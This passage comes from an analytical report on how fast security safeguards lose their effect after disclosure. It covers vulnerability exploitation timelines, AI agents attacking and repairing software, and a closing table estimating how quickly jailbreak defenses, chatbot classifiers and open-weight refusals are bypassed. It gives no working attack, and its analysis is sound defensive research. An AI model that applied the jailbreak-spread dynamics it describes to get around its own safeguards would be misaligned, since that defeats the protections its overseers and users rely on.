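Software vulnerabilities provide a more direct way to check the effect of disclosure. Like a trading strategy published in a journal, a vulnerability has a publication date, after which everyone can learn about it. But defenders also learn what to fix, so disclosure can shorten the time a weakness exists while making it more dangerous until it is fixed.

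In the best-known historical measurement, *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched records from 11 million computers that ran Symantec's security software and identified 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure. Attackers had used them for an average of 312 days, and attacks using 15 of the 18 had reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

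Part of that jump may be due to measurement. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterward, and the two sets of records may not catch the same share of attacks. They also had no comparison group of similar vulnerabilities that stayed secret. Still, the change in counting method is unlikely to explain the largest increases. Bilge and Dumitras declined to calculate a half-life because 58 percent of the antivirus signatures linked to these flaws were still detecting attacks when they wrote. Patches were usually available by then, so many of the targets had presumably not installed them.

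Of the vulnerabilities that attackers first exploited after disclosure, 42 percent were exploited within 30 days. More recent figures are hard to reconcile. Google's average time to exploit, measured from a patch's release to the first attack, was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the average at about minus 7 days, meaning that attackers typically struck before a patch was available. But *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) found a median of 298 days between disclosure and the first evidence of exploitation.

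Some of the disagreement comes from the different starting dates, but more comes from how attacks are dated. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data, 2,401 of 3,756 exploitation dates are the days on which a catalog listed the flaw, which could be years after the first attack. Their 298 days is therefore better read as an upper limit, even though they excluded the days when catalogs added large batches. In their first attempt, 40 percent of the supposed attack dates were actually the dates on which somebody had published code for an attack.

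Security companies' figures probably overstate how fast attackers move, since the companies mostly see flaws that attackers rushed to use. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, covers one such report, from the security company Rapid7. Cerrudo (2026), in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*, reports that where attack code was public, attackers used 91 percent of the exploited flaws within 48 hours.

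These figures leave out the flaws that nobody attacks, which are the great majority. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 vulnerabilities published between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, there was evidence of attacks on between 1.4 and 2.4 percent of them, depending on the group of companies. Disclosure leads to attacks within days on the small minority that appeal to attackers, and apparently to no attacks on the rest.

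Attacks do seem to be getting faster, which supports the finding that newer disclosures decay faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) found that in a European catalog of exploited flaws, almost none of the oldest were attacked before disclosure or within a week after it, but a large share of the newest were. Catalogs that started recently can only list old flaws late, which exaggerates the change, but the conclusion that attackers now need only days still held when the affected years were excluded.

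Mosk also describes something close to an experiment on disclosure. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of large American organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The number of vulnerabilities these organizations disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese companies, which could not get the model. Attackers still exploited about 6.5 of each month's newly disclosed flaws within three months, the same as before the launch, even though public attack code increased by about two-thirds. This suggests that attackers do not use everything that becomes public.

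Attackers seem to choose the most profitable flaws available. The numbers are small, though, so Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise. Outside researchers who are paid for each flaw they report also went where they could earn more. After the launch, those who had worked only on these organizations' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

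In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (October 2026) had AI agents attack and repair five pieces of software whose flaws were not public. The attacking agent could read each repair before trying again, and it won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defending agent had changed the code. This result is less bad for the defender than it sounds, because the attacker also won if the repair broke the software, and the rounds continued the same sessions, so they are not 115 independent failures.

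In a separate count, testers found that another attack worked in 92 of 524 periods (18 percent) after the original attack had stopped working. Some of those periods covered unfinished repairs. Even so, blocking a reported attack may not fix the underlying weakness, and the same could be true of blocking a jailbreak. Heldt and colleagues also tested agents on 209 public vulnerabilities, but they caution that the comparison can't isolate the effect of disclosure because the tasks differed in difficulty and scoring.

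### AI and the speed of attacks

AI is letting attackers make attempts faster. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on November 24 that attacks using AI had increased since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use AI agents built on software originally meant for testing a company's own defenses. These agents are faster and cheaper than people working without them, search more thoroughly, and learn immediately from their failures.

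The NCSC found that these attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. It also described the agents as noisy, and so easy to detect for now. In the earlier formulas, AI raises the number of attempts per day and lowers the cost of each, while the noise raises the chance that each attempt alerts the defender. A limit on attempts per account therefore becomes more valuable as AI gets cheaper.

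How much AI has already shortened attack times is unclear. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reports a measurable change in how fast vulnerabilities are discovered and exploited. But *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI appeared in only 8 percent of the incidents Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026, and Kutscher does not attribute the breaches of 2025 directly to AI. The fall in attack times from 2018 to 2025 therefore probably had other causes, such as greater use of undisclosed flaws.

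Defenders are also getting faster. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* reports that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. In the earlier example, attackers took 30 days to find a working method and defenders took 7 to repair the safeguard, so attackers had a working method 19 percent of the time. That share stays the same if both sides become ten times as fast, but rises to 70 percent if only the attackers do. A fixed safeguard is the extreme case because nobody repairs it.

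### Estimates for each type of safeguard

No published study seems to estimate how long AI safeguards last from the decay of trading strategies. The ranges below are judgments based on the AI cases, not statistical confidence intervals. The method from finance is more useful here than the numbers. It shows why a safeguard's test score needs a discount even before attackers adapt, and why some protection may remain after the decay.

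For a safeguard that many people attack, the time to half effect has two parts:

time to half effect = time to find a method + time for it to reach half of the attackers

A new attack can take much longer to spread among attackers than to be discovered. Language models could rewrite spam convincingly from late 2022, but they weren't writing half of it until about April 2025. A jailbreak posted on a popular forum could spread much faster, and one that its finder keeps secret may never reach half of the attackers.

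| Fixed safeguard | Time to first exploitation | Time to half effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter at a large provider | Up to a week | 1 to 12 months | Weak |
| Spam filter that few people study | | 1 to 5 years | Fair |
| Payment-fraud model | Days to weeks | 3 months to 2 years | Weak |
| Malware detector that few criminals target | | 1.5 to 4 years | Fair |
| Malware detector that criminals test against | Days to weeks | 1 to 18 months | Very weak |
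| Research defense against jailbreaks, attacked by experts | Minutes to days | Often no time at all | Good |
| Chatbot with strong classifiers | 1 day to 3 months | 2 weeks to 18 months | Weak |
| Refusals in an open-weight model | Minutes to hours | Days to months | Weak |

Two cells are empty because ordinary filters and detectors miss some spam and malware from the first day, so a first exploitation means little. All the ranges assume that nobody updates the safeguard and that attackers have the AI tools of late 2026 and can tell when they have succeeded.

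The range for a large provider's spam filter is based on the assumption that spammers would need months to wear down a filter that combines many clues, although they beat single defenses at Hotmail within a week. For the payment-fraud model, the upper end applies if little changes beyond drift, as in the replayed payments, and the lower end applies if thieves learn from refusals. The range for untargeted malware detectors is based mainly on Android data, and Windows detectors may last longer. There is no direct measurement for detectors that criminals test against, only the expectation that they fail sooner than Drebin did.

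The lower end of the first range for chatbots reflects the six hours the UK institute needed for GPT-5.5, and the upper end allows for a safeguard slightly stronger than the prototype that survived Anthropic's two-month bounty. The time to half effect then depends mostly on how fast a method spreads. For an open-weight model, the estimate depends on how quickly users switch to a shared copy without the refusals.

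If AI lets attackers make ten times as many attempts a day, the time to first exploitation could fall to as little as a tenth of what it is now. The time to half effect would probably fall by less, because faster attempts don't make people share a jailbreak sooner. But if AI agents became good enough for each attacker to find their own jailbreak, jailbreaks would no longer have to spread, and the two times would be nearly the same.
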